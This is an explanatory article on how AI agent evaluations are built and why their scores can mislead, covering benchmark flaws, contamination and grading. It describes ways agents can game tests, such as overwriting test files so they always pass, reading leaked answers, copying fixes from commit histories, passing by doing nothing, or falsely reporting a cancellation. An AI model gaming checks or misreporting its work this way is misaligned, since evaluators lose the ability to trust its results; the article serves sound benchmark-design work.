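# Evaluating AI agents: how risk and output quality are measured, and whether the measurements are valid

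## What it means to evaluate an agent

An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI system receives a task and a set of tools, acts over many steps, and gets a score for what it did. Developers use these tests to compare models and to decide whether a product is ready for release. Outside researchers and governments use them to look for dangers. In most earlier tests of language models, the model gave one answer to a question, and the evaluator compared that answer with a key. *Methodological Challenges in Agentic Evaluations of AI Systems* distinguishes agentic evaluations by interaction, since they set a complex task that requires the system to act on an environment.

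The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of more than forty experts and reports no consensus. Some definitions require only tool use, others the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and others continual learning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses accomplishing tasks independently on the user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which stresses that the language model directs its own steps and tool use. A mechanical definition works better for measurement, because anyone can check whether a system meets it. Under such a definition, an agent is a model that uses tools in a loop to act on an environment in pursuit of a task. In each turn of the loop, the agent reads the current state, decides on an action, executes it and observes the result (Wiedmann,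 Girrbach and colleagues, 2026, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*).

### The parts of a test

The model inside that loop only takes in and produces text. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, consists of the prompts, tools and control code that let the model act. It passes the model's tool calls to other software, feeds the results back, shortens the history when it grows too long and stops the run. The environment is whatever the agent acts on during the test, such as a website, a folder of files, a database or a simulated customer.

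A run produces a trajectory, the full sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations. The log stores the trajectory, the inputs and the grading. The outcome is the answer, file or changed state of the environment that the run leaves behind. A grader scores the run. It may be a rule, a set of software tests, a person, or a second language model, called a model judge.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight-booking agent to show why trajectory and outcome need separate names. The agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

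### One run, from instruction to score

*τ²-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The airline's policy allows a cancellation only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. The cancellation tool doesn't check these conditions, so the policy requires the agent to check them before calling the tool.

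Suppose a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket because her plans have changed. She bought it thirteen days ago without insurance, but she says she booked it this morning. The agent should refuse and leave the reservation unchanged. (*Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration page that lists a few of the benchmark's tasks, has a case with the same false claim and the same thirteen days.)

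Before the run starts, the test software loads a fresh copy of the reservations database and puts the policy into the agent's instructions. A second language model plays the customer, using instructions that cover who she is, why she is calling, and how she should behave. For example, she should reveal details only when the agent asks and never invent any. After the customer makes her request, the agent asks for her user ID and reservation number, calls a tool that reads the reservation, and finds the booking date. At each turn, the agent can either write to the customer or call one tool. The customer may plead or insist. The conversation ends when the simulated customer outputs a stop marker or the agent transfers her to a human colleague.

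*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, describes the scoring rule it took from *τ²-Bench*. The software replays the task's stored list of correct actions on another fresh database and compares the result with the database the agent left. It also checks that the agent told the customer every fact the case requires. A run scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. When a cancellation is forbidden, the correct actions change nothing, so the agent passes the database check if it leaves the records as they were.

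A polite transcript, a wrongly changed database and a correct refusal are separate facts about such a run, and any one can easily occur without the others. The agent can sympathise, accept the customer's story about this morning, and cancel the booking. It can call the cancellation tool and then, three turns later, politely refuse to cancel, when the airline has already lost the fare. It can also tell the customer that her booking is cancelled without calling any tool, which leaves the database intact but misinforms her. An agent that gives up after one message leaves the same intact database as an agent that checks the date and explains the rule. The grader determines which of these differences affect the score. In *AppSci-Bench*, for instance, a model judge assesses compliance with the policy, but its verdict carries zero weight.

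### How this differs from marking an answer

An agent can reach an outcome by many routes, including some that the test's author did not foresee, so the right answer is usually harder to write down in advance than it is for an exam. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a *τ²-Bench* task by finding a loophole that served the customer better than the expected solution. According to the company's fuller account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets passengers change cabin, and tickets in the other cabins permit flight changes. The model therefore moved customers up a cabin first and changed the flight afterwards. It also treated cancelling and rebooking as something other than a change. Only a refusal counted as correct, so the scores fell. The behaviour stopped once the developers stated in the policy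 that it was meant to prevent every path to a change. The original runs are hard to call plain failures, because the task had left the airline's intention open. Answer keys can also be wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned set of airline tasks mentions keys that cancelled flights the policy forbids cancelling.

Actions also have side effects. An agent that books the right new flight may have deleted the wrong old one, and a grader that checks only for the new booking will miss the deletion. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue in their introduction to *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation* that evaluators must therefore examine the entire trajectory, partly because an agent with tools can take shortcuts. The environment also changes in response to the agent. The simulated customer's messages depend on what the agent wrote before, so two runs of the same task soon diverge, and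 an early mistake can spoil the rest of the run.

Agents with the same score can differ greatly in cost. On *TAU-bench Airline*, a Princeton leaderboard for the older version of the airline test, two agents built on models from early 2025 both solved 22% of the tasks, but one cost $2.00 and the other cost $20.16.

Chance affects agents' scores more than it affects the results of most exams. Wiedmann and colleagues ran agents on four tasks from astrophysics and genomics, varying what the agents knew, how long they had and which model they ran on, and collected more than 18,000 trajectories. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. That share will differ for other tasks, but a single run is weak evidence on almost any task.

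An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). The scaffold can also change how models rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar the rankings of the same models were under different scaffolds, with higher values meaning closer agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, although the interval around the lower figure runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Small samples make the scaffold's effect harder to measure. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved one model's score on fifteen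 retail tasks by 0.267, or four tasks, but the noise in a single trial was already two tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) seems to point the other way, but the conflict is smaller than it looks. Across 642 coding tasks, three models and three scaffolds, the task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether runs succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Token use varied more between scaffolds, and one model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per solved task in one scaffold as in another. If about half of all runs succeed, 0.3% of the variance means that the scaffolds' average success rates typically lie almost three percentage points from their common mean. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, papers present gains of two to four points as meaningful advances. The three scaffolds in *SWE-Bench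 Pro V2* may also resemble one another more than a standardised scaffold resembles Claude Code.

### Capability, propensity and risk

People run these tests to learn about an agent's capability, propensity and risk. Capability is what the agent can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Risk is the likelihood and severity of the harm that would result from its use. For example, any working airline agent has the capability to cancel a ticket against the rules, because its tool allows it. Whether it does so when a customer pleads depends on its propensity.

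Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. For capability they use a standard curve from educational testing,

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the item, $a$ the steepness of the curve, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one,

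$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

where $\theta$ is now the strength of the tendency and $A$ scales the peak to 1. Success is likely only between the lower limit $b_l$ and the upper limit $b_u$. Readiness to refuse has this shape. An airline agent with too little of it gives refunds away, and one with too much turns down the customer who really did book this morning.

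To test the model, the researchers pushed language models from six families towards either end of four tendencies, including risk aversion and the habit of answering without knowing. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. The new test items were multiple-choice questions, made easy so that ability would not affect the results, and it is not yet known how well the method works for long runs with tools. *PropensityBench* (2025) separates propensity from capability differently. It gives agents both safe and harmful tools, either of which can complete the task, so an agent that picks a harmful tool does not do so for lack of an alternative. It then sends messages that put the agent under pressure.

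Risk depends on facts outside the agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the consequences of a capability depend on the tools, permissions and support around it, and that a deployment may acquire new tools after its evaluation. If the airline's booking system rejected cancellations that break the rules, the agent would be just as likely to give in to a pleading customer, but it could not cancel her ticket. Propensity findings also become outdated. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that results from historical data stop being reliable when an agent deals with an unbounded and changing set of other parties, and that the less a deployer knows about conditions of use, the more it must rely on measuring capability. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability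 or behaviour.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it under conditions that should make no difference, such as another random seed or another grader. An agent's own reliability, meaning how consistently it succeeds, is a separate property, so a reliable test can show that an agent is erratic. A reliable measurement can still be wrong. For example, a grader that passes every run that leaves the database unchanged will return the same verdict each time, but it will still pass the agent that lied to the customer.

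*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of a score for a proposed use. Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the test. In the paper's example, solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems is fairly good evidence that a system can also solve textbook linear algebra problems, but hardly any evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, a high pass rate on the airline tasks is decent evidence of how an agent will handle similar requests under the same policy, but much weaker evidence that it "follows company rules".

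Several kinds of validity need separate names, because a test can have one and lack another.

| Kind | Question | A failure in the airline test |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | Can an agent solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test? | The policy is ambiguous, and a competent agent fails |
| Outcome validity | Does a run pass if and only if the agent did the task? | The agent falsely reports a cancellation and passes |
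| Internal validity | Is the score free of flaws in the test itself? | The simulated customer forgets to make her request |
| Content validity | Do the tasks cover the relevant cases? | Every task calls for a refusal, so constant refusal wins |
| Construct validity | Does the score reflect the concept in its name? | A "safety" score mostly tracks skill at comparing dates |
| External validity | Does the result hold in other settings? | Real customers argue for longer than simulated ones |
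| Predictive validity | Does the score forecast results measured later or elsewhere? | Pass rates bear no relation to errors after launch |
| Consequential validity | What follows from using the test? | Developers train for refusals, and entitled customers lose out |

One way to check construct validity is to see whether tests of the same concept agree (convergent validity) and tests of different concepts diverge (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied both checks to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks under the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently, and one widely used measure of social bias agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad, since two tests may use different but defensible definitions of a concept. Still, "scored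 well on safety" means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

All 56 of those benchmarks were single-turn, so the problem did not start with agents. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had found it on a larger scale when 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Nearly half of the papers that defined what they measured used a contested definition. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% had any evidence of construct validity.

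### From a score to a decision

People usually infer from an agent's score that it has a capability, and from the capability that it will be useful at work. They also use scores to conclude that an agent is safe to deploy. Any one of these inferences can be wrong even if the others are right.

An agent's score can understate or overstate its capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it), and an agent may have one without the other. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model has zero successes in a hundred attempts, this is most often a sign of a broken task. Scores can also be too high, for example because the tasks were in the model's training data.

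A capable agent may still be of little use. Chen and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers unexpectedly took longer to complete their tasks with agent tools than without them. An airline agent could decide every case correctly but ask customers so many questions that they phone the call centre instead.

Inferring safety from a score is riskier still, because an incompetent agent can look well-behaved. An agent that can't operate the cancellation tool will never cancel a ticket wrongly, and an agent that refuses every request will pass every task in which the request is forbidden. A test may also put too little pressure on the agent. Tabassi and colleagues note that agentic systems with good results on model-level safety benchmarks often fail when testers deliberately try to make them misbehave. A small test can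 also miss rare errors. The airline test in *AppSci-Bench* has 50 scored cases. If an agent wrongly grants one forbidden cancellation request in a hundred, and the errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance of handling fifty such requests without a mistake. An airline that receives ten thousand of these requests a month would then pay for about a hundred wrongful cancellations.

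## Tasks, environments and scoring rules

A benchmark task consists of an instruction for the agent, the tools it may use, a starting state for the environment and a reference solution to score against. In the airline test, the starting state is a database of reservations and the reference solution is a list of correct actions. Terminal-Bench tests work at a computer's command line. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, each task is a folder that holds an instruction, a container (a sealed copy of a computer system that starts identical in every run) and a test script.

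Authors can also collect tasks instead of writing them. SWE-bench, a test of software repair from 2023, consists of problems that developers of 12 open-source Python projects had already reported and fixed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent receives the problem report and the code from before the repair, and is scored with tests it can't see. These are the tests that accompanied the developers' repair, plus older tests that check whether the agent has broken anything else. The developers' repair serves as the reference solution. Such tasks take little effort to produce, but the developers wrote their tests to check their own repair, not every repair that would work.

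### What fixed rules get wrong

The simplest scoring rule is string matching, which compares the agent's answer with a reference text. A strict version requires the two to be identical, and a looser one requires only that the answer contain the reference. The looser version passes bad work when an agent lists every possible answer, since one of them will match. The grading in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a journey when the correct answer was 63 minutes. String matching can also reject correct answers that are in an unexpected format. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) mention grading software that requires an answer to begin with "Answer:", so an agent that wasn't told about the format can be right and still score nothing.

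Evaluations usually score code with unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check the outputs. A faulty program passes if none of those inputs triggers the fault. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned version of SWE-bench, without a correct repair. These errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Even when code works, a project's maintainers may still reject it. Unit tests also reject correct code when they depend on details the agent had no way to know. In one SWE-bench task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the problem description. An agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails with an import error.

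The third rule compares the final state of the environment with a reference state, as in the airline test. It passes bad work when the state it inspects is only a sign of success. CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable web applications, includes an attack where the agent makes a database pause and learns its contents from the delay. The grader checked the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. This flaw raised scores by 32.5%.

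State comparison marks good work as failed when more than one final state is defensible. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found an example in the airline's compensation rules, which refer to confirming the facts and "changing or cancelling". Agents consistently took this to mean that a customer who keeps her booking gets no compensation certificate, but the reference solution issues one. On the two tasks that depend on this clause, three models passed once in 24 combined attempts.

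### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues sort such errors with two conditions. Let $C$ mean that the agent has the ability under test, $S$ that it succeeded at the task, and $P$ that it got a passing score. Then

$$C \iff S \quad \text{(task validity)}, \qquad S \iff P \quad \text{(outcome validity)}.$$

If both hold, then $C \iff P$, which is what most readers of a leaderboard assume. Each equivalence can fail in two directions. An agent may succeed through a shortcut without having the ability, or have the ability but face an impossible task. Similarly, a grader may be too lenient and pass unfinished work, or too strict and fail finished work. The conditions are too demanding to apply literally, because an agent's results vary from run to run and few abilities are all-or-nothing. They are more useful as a guide to where a test might be flawed. A plausible average score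 is weak evidence that a test is sound, because impossible tasks lower scores and tasks that can be passed without the ability raise them. These errors can roughly cancel in the average while still producing the wrong ranking of agents.

The researchers drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from these conditions, a survey of 17 popular benchmarks and their own experience. It has separate parts for task validity, outcome validity and the reporting of results. They applied it to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting. Eight of the ten came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design.

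Counts like these treat a small flaw and a ruinous one alike, so the measured effects are more informative.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | An agent that does nothing passes every task whose correct outcome is an unchanged database | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (software work) | The agent can overwrite the files that test its code | Up to 100 points too high |
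| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests vary the numbers fed to the code but not their arrangement in memory | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Matching ignores irrelevant extra text, and a model judge accepts empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Live websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from work that agents had produced. The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show how much an agent could gain by exploiting the flaw, and an agent that doesn't try to exploit it might gain much less.

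### The agent that does nothing

τ-bench is the 2024 original of the airline test. In 38% of its 50 airline tasks, or 19, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that returns only empty replies changes nothing, so it passes those 19 tasks and fails the other 31, for a score of 38%. An agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 35%.

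The result makes any middling score on this test hard to interpret. An agent that handles 25 of the 31 legitimate requests correctly but grants every forbidden one would score 50%, as would an agent that refuses every forbidden request but handles only six legitimate ones correctly. The first would cost the airline money, while the second would leave customers having to phone for help. Separate scores for the two groups of tasks would distinguish these agents. The problem is much smaller in the retail half of τ-bench, where only 6% of tasks are of the forbidden kind.

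Zhu and colleagues treat the case in one place as a failure of task validity and in another as a breach of their outcome checks. The first description fits if the task is only to leave the booking alone, because the empty agent did that without knowing any ticket rules. The second fits if the task is to tell the customer no and explain why, because the empty agent didn't do that and the grader passed it anyway. The second is more helpful to a designer because it suggests checking what the agent told the customer as well as what it did to the database. *τ²-Bench* has such a check, but an empty reply still passes when the case doesn't require the agent to state a particular fact.

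### Errors in half of the airline tasks

The do-nothing agent exploits tasks that work as intended, but many of the airline tasks were flawed. In *SABER* (2025), Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks. The retail tasks often left out details, for instance by telling the agent to pay with "the credit card" when the customer has several. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, which cites this work, 24 of the 50 airline tasks were flawed.

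Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked the same 50 tasks before they knew of the Amazon audit and found errors in 25 of them (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*). Nine had answer keys that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database, tools or grading. In one task, the tool for upgrading a customer's cabin changed the price but not the cabin. In two others, the reference solution cancelled a flight whose date had already passed. Both audits flagged 20 of the same tasks, but nine more were flagged by only one audit, so even careful reviewers can disagree about whether a task is broken. Language models did worse as auditors. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers had identified by hand and 12 that they had not.

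Kirgis and colleagues measured the effect of the errors using the chance that an agent solves a task in all five of five attempts. Averaged over 13 agents, this rose from 20.8% on the full set to 40.0% without the flawed tasks. The average on the flawed half was therefore only about 1.6%. Some of that gap arises because the researchers began their search for flaws with tasks that almost no agent solved. Such a search is good at finding answer keys that reject correct work but can easily miss tasks that are too easy to pass, so the corrected score could still be too high for some agents.

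Several groups have since repaired the test. The Amazon team released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, and Princeton's leaderboard has a Benchmark page for the 26 tasks that remained after the first audit. In March 2026 the maintainers of τ²-Bench released τ³-Bench and marked the original code as outdated. Sierra, the company behind τ²-Bench, credits many of the corrections to Amazon's audits and some to Anthropic. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to fix CVE-Bench during its development, which reduced overestimation by 33 points.

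τ³-Bench only partly repaired the airline tasks. By Cao's count, it changed 29 of the 50, including all seven on which Cao had found that an ambiguous policy clause affected the scoring. But the maintainers changed the instructions to the simulated customer or the reference actions, not the policy. The policy is still unclear on whether an agent may upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change the flight, the manoeuvre that Claude Opus 4.5 discovered. It is allowed in one repaired task and refused in another, so anyone who writes a new task under the same policy will have to guess whether to allow it.

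Cao also estimated how the seven ambiguous tasks affect comparisons between models. Leaving them out raised GPT-5's score on *τ²-Bench* from 60.0% to 64.5% but changed the other two models' scores by less than a point. GPT-5's result on these tasks rests on 28 runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The retail policy has two ambiguous clauses, but neither affected a score, because the retail tools reject a second change to an order however the agent interprets the policy. Strict tools make scoring cleaner but test less, because the software enforces some of the rules that the agent would otherwise have to apply itself.

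Repairs can also make new scores incomparable with older ones. Terminal-Bench handles this with version numbers. A change in the first digit means evaluators must rerun their agents, a change in the second means they only need to regrade the stored runs, and a change in the third means old scores remain valid. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and dropped eight. Two of the eight had become too easy to distinguish the latest models, and two had public solutions.

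### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

OpenAI first tried to clean up SWE-bench in 2024, when it had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers came to routinely report scores on this set when announcing new models. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models or flaws in the test.

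OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a specific implementation, as with `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One such task came from a repair of three separate faults. Its description covers only one of them but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

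The 59.4% is a share of the problems that were hard for o3, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all of them were impossible and all the other tasks were sound, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, barely above the record at the time. Like the audit of the airline test, this one started from failures, so it provides little evidence about tests that are too lenient. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and advised other developers to stop as well.

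OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, which has longer tasks and draws on private as well as public code. Later that year, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while engineers, reviewing separately with five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

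The record score of 80.3% is suspiciously high. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that check too little, which an incomplete repair can pass. Close to another quarter of the tasks have tests or descriptions that should make a competent agent fail, so honest work should score no more than about 75%. Lucky guesses at unstated requirements may account for some of the difference, and so may copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, the stored records of every past change.

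OpenAI attributes the problems to the fact that developers write problem reports, fixes and tests for one another, often in the middle of a long discussion that the agent never sees. It did not name a replacement benchmark, but it now wants experienced programmers to write benchmarks specifically for testing agents.

### Contamination

A model may also have learned the answers in training, which evaluators call contamination. Benchmarks taken from public code are especially exposed, because developers train their models on the same code. A model that has seen the answers may not be reciting them, but its score is weaker evidence that it can solve tasks it hasn't seen.

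To look for contamination in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 was given the reference repair and varied its approach to draw out details, while a model judge rated how much each reply revealed. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini could produce a task's description and repair from its identification number alone. GPT-5's questions might have given away the answers, so OpenAI had another model judge check the strongest cases for this.

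A model that can recall a task when questioned may not have used that memory during the test, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points the leak added to scores. Ordinary test runs provide stronger evidence of such use. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning included a statement that such a parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, and a guess that hidden tests would check for it.

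Contamination and bad tests therefore make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the task description doesn't give, an agent that has only the description will almost certainly fail, but one that has memorized the repair can pass. A benchmark with many such tests increasingly ranks strong models by what they have memorized. The same probe on SWE-bench Pro found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete repair. Developers can reduce the risk by putting benchmark files behind passwords and by filtering their training data for the marker strings that some benchmark creators put in those files. Tasks that experts write privately are safer but cost more.

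### Scores that are too low

An agent can also fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability, such as a missing tool. Kirgis and colleagues describe a cybersecurity evaluation in which the research group Transluce raised performance by 10% by installing missing Python packages. In many agent evaluations, tool-use errors account for at least half of failed tasks. Some of those errors are the agent's fault, but evaluators can count them only by reading the logs.

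Instructions can also be at fault. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes a task that omits the file path its grader requires, so an agent that does the work but saves it in another sensible place fails. In another case, a benchmark told agents to abstain when unsure, while the scaffold encouraged them to return as much as they could.

Websites and other online services often limit how many requests they accept in a given period. On WebArena, these rate limits kept agents from completing tasks, and the benchmark counted the unfinished tasks as agent failures. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the test software detect such interruptions and halt the evaluation.

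Limits on time and tokens have a larger effect. In one study of cyberattacks that Kirgis and colleagues cite, performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens, up to 50 million per run. A test with a smaller limit would have understated what the same agent could do for an attacker who allowed it more tokens. But when Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents five, ten or twenty minutes for scientific tasks, the extra time helped only if the agent had enough information about the task or ran on a capable enough model.

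The same limit can also suit one model better than another. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and the strongest models now rarely run out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and often struggled to stay within the cap on output length. The maintainers had not enabled a setting with a higher cap that might have helped it.

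Scaffolds raise the same difficulty. Companies increasingly train their models to work in their own coding products, so testing a model in a neutral third-party scaffold may understate how well it works for customers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, changes to the scaffold have raised leading models' performance on SWE-bench by as much as 20%. A common scaffold shows which model does best under identical conditions, but a buyer would probably rather know how each model does in the product it comes with. Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and scaffold, which at least lets readers make the two comparisons separately.

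Misleadingly low scores are most dangerous when a test measures a dangerous ability. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it had underestimated models' skill at cyberattacks because some runs ended in refusals, with models either declining outright or ceasing to engage with the task. In a test of whether a model could help an attacker, a refusal is closer to a missing result than to a failure, whereas an unwarranted refusal by a customer-service agent is an ordinary failure.

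### How much computing power matters

The machine a test runs on can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing through crashes that mostly had nothing to do with the model. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system killed any container that went over that amount, even for a moment, while the official leaderboard's system allowed containers to exceed it briefly.

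Anthropic then ran one Claude model, with the same scaffold and tasks, under six settings that ranged from the strict ceiling to no ceiling. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no ceiling than with the strict one, and the increase had two causes.

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes. The share of runs lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate stayed within the noise because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain all of the gain. The agents had also begun to succeed with methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistical task, some models start by installing a large set of standard software, which exhausts the memory under a tight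 limit before they write any of the solution, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory.

Tight and generous resource limits are both reasonable settings, since one tests frugal programming and the other tests making good use of a powerful machine. A score reported without its resource limits doesn't show which skill the test rewarded, and in that sense a task's validity depends on the hardware. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings. Many of the gains that papers present as advances fall into this category. Anthropic also suggests that benchmarks specify a guaranteed allocation and a separate, higher limit, close enough together that scores at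 the two differ by no more than noise. Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its resources this way and now has fewer timeouts and errors.

### Checks before release

A designer can catch many of these faults before testing any model. One way is to write a solver, a program that carries out the reference solution in the real environment and should pass every task. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds emotional customers to tests like the airline one, replayed its tasks' reference actions in this way. It also reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and corrected 101 of them, so automatic replay alone is not enough.

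When a solver already knows the answer, its success shows only that a passing solution exists. In SWE-bench Verified, the developers' own fixes pass the tests, including those that nobody could satisfy from the description alone. There is stronger evidence that a task can be done as given when a person who has seen only the instruction completes it with the agent's tools. *τ-Emotion-Bench* reports that a person did so on selected tasks that every model had failed in every trial.

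The opposite check is to run agents that should fail. An agent that does nothing should score zero, and so should one that pastes the whole database into its reply. On τ-bench, these two strategies together passed 40% of the airline tasks. When the correct response is to refuse and leave the environment unchanged, an agent that does nothing will pass unless the designer grades the refusal itself. If the refusal isn't graded, the do-nothing score should appear beside every published result as a baseline. Designers should also investigate suspiciously consistent success. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, agents succeeded every time at one type of attack, and the designers discovered that the agents could reach the target server directly from inside the test network. Success rates fell by 10% after the designers closed that route.

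Designers also have to keep the answers and tests out of the agent's reach. KernelBench failed to clear the correct results from the graphics processor's memory, where an agent's code could read them. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list and overwrite the files without the password, so it could replace a test with the statement that 1 equals 1, which always passes. Scaffolds can also leak test material. In December 2025 Princeton removed a set of results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the scaffold's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. For tasks built on real software projects, the designer also has to remove the later history from the agent's copy of the code and keep the tests on a separate machine until the agent has finished.

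## Model judges, human graders and the reading of logs

String matching, unit tests and state comparison all require someone to write down the right result before the run. A company whose agent serves real customers can't do this for requests that haven't arrived yet. Fixed rules also tend to ignore how the agent reached its result. If a customer is eligible for a refund, an airline agent that pays it without checking eligibility leaves the same records as one that checks, but it may later pay a customer who isn't eligible. Evaluators therefore also use people or model judges to read the run and grade it.

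### How a model judge works

A model judge receives material from the run and instructions for grading it. The material may be just the customer's request and the agent's final reply, or every message, tool call and tool result. It may also include the policy the agent had to follow. The instructions include a rubric, which describes what counts as a pass or a failure, or what each point on a scale means. The judge usually writes an explanation and then gives a verdict in a fixed format that software can read.

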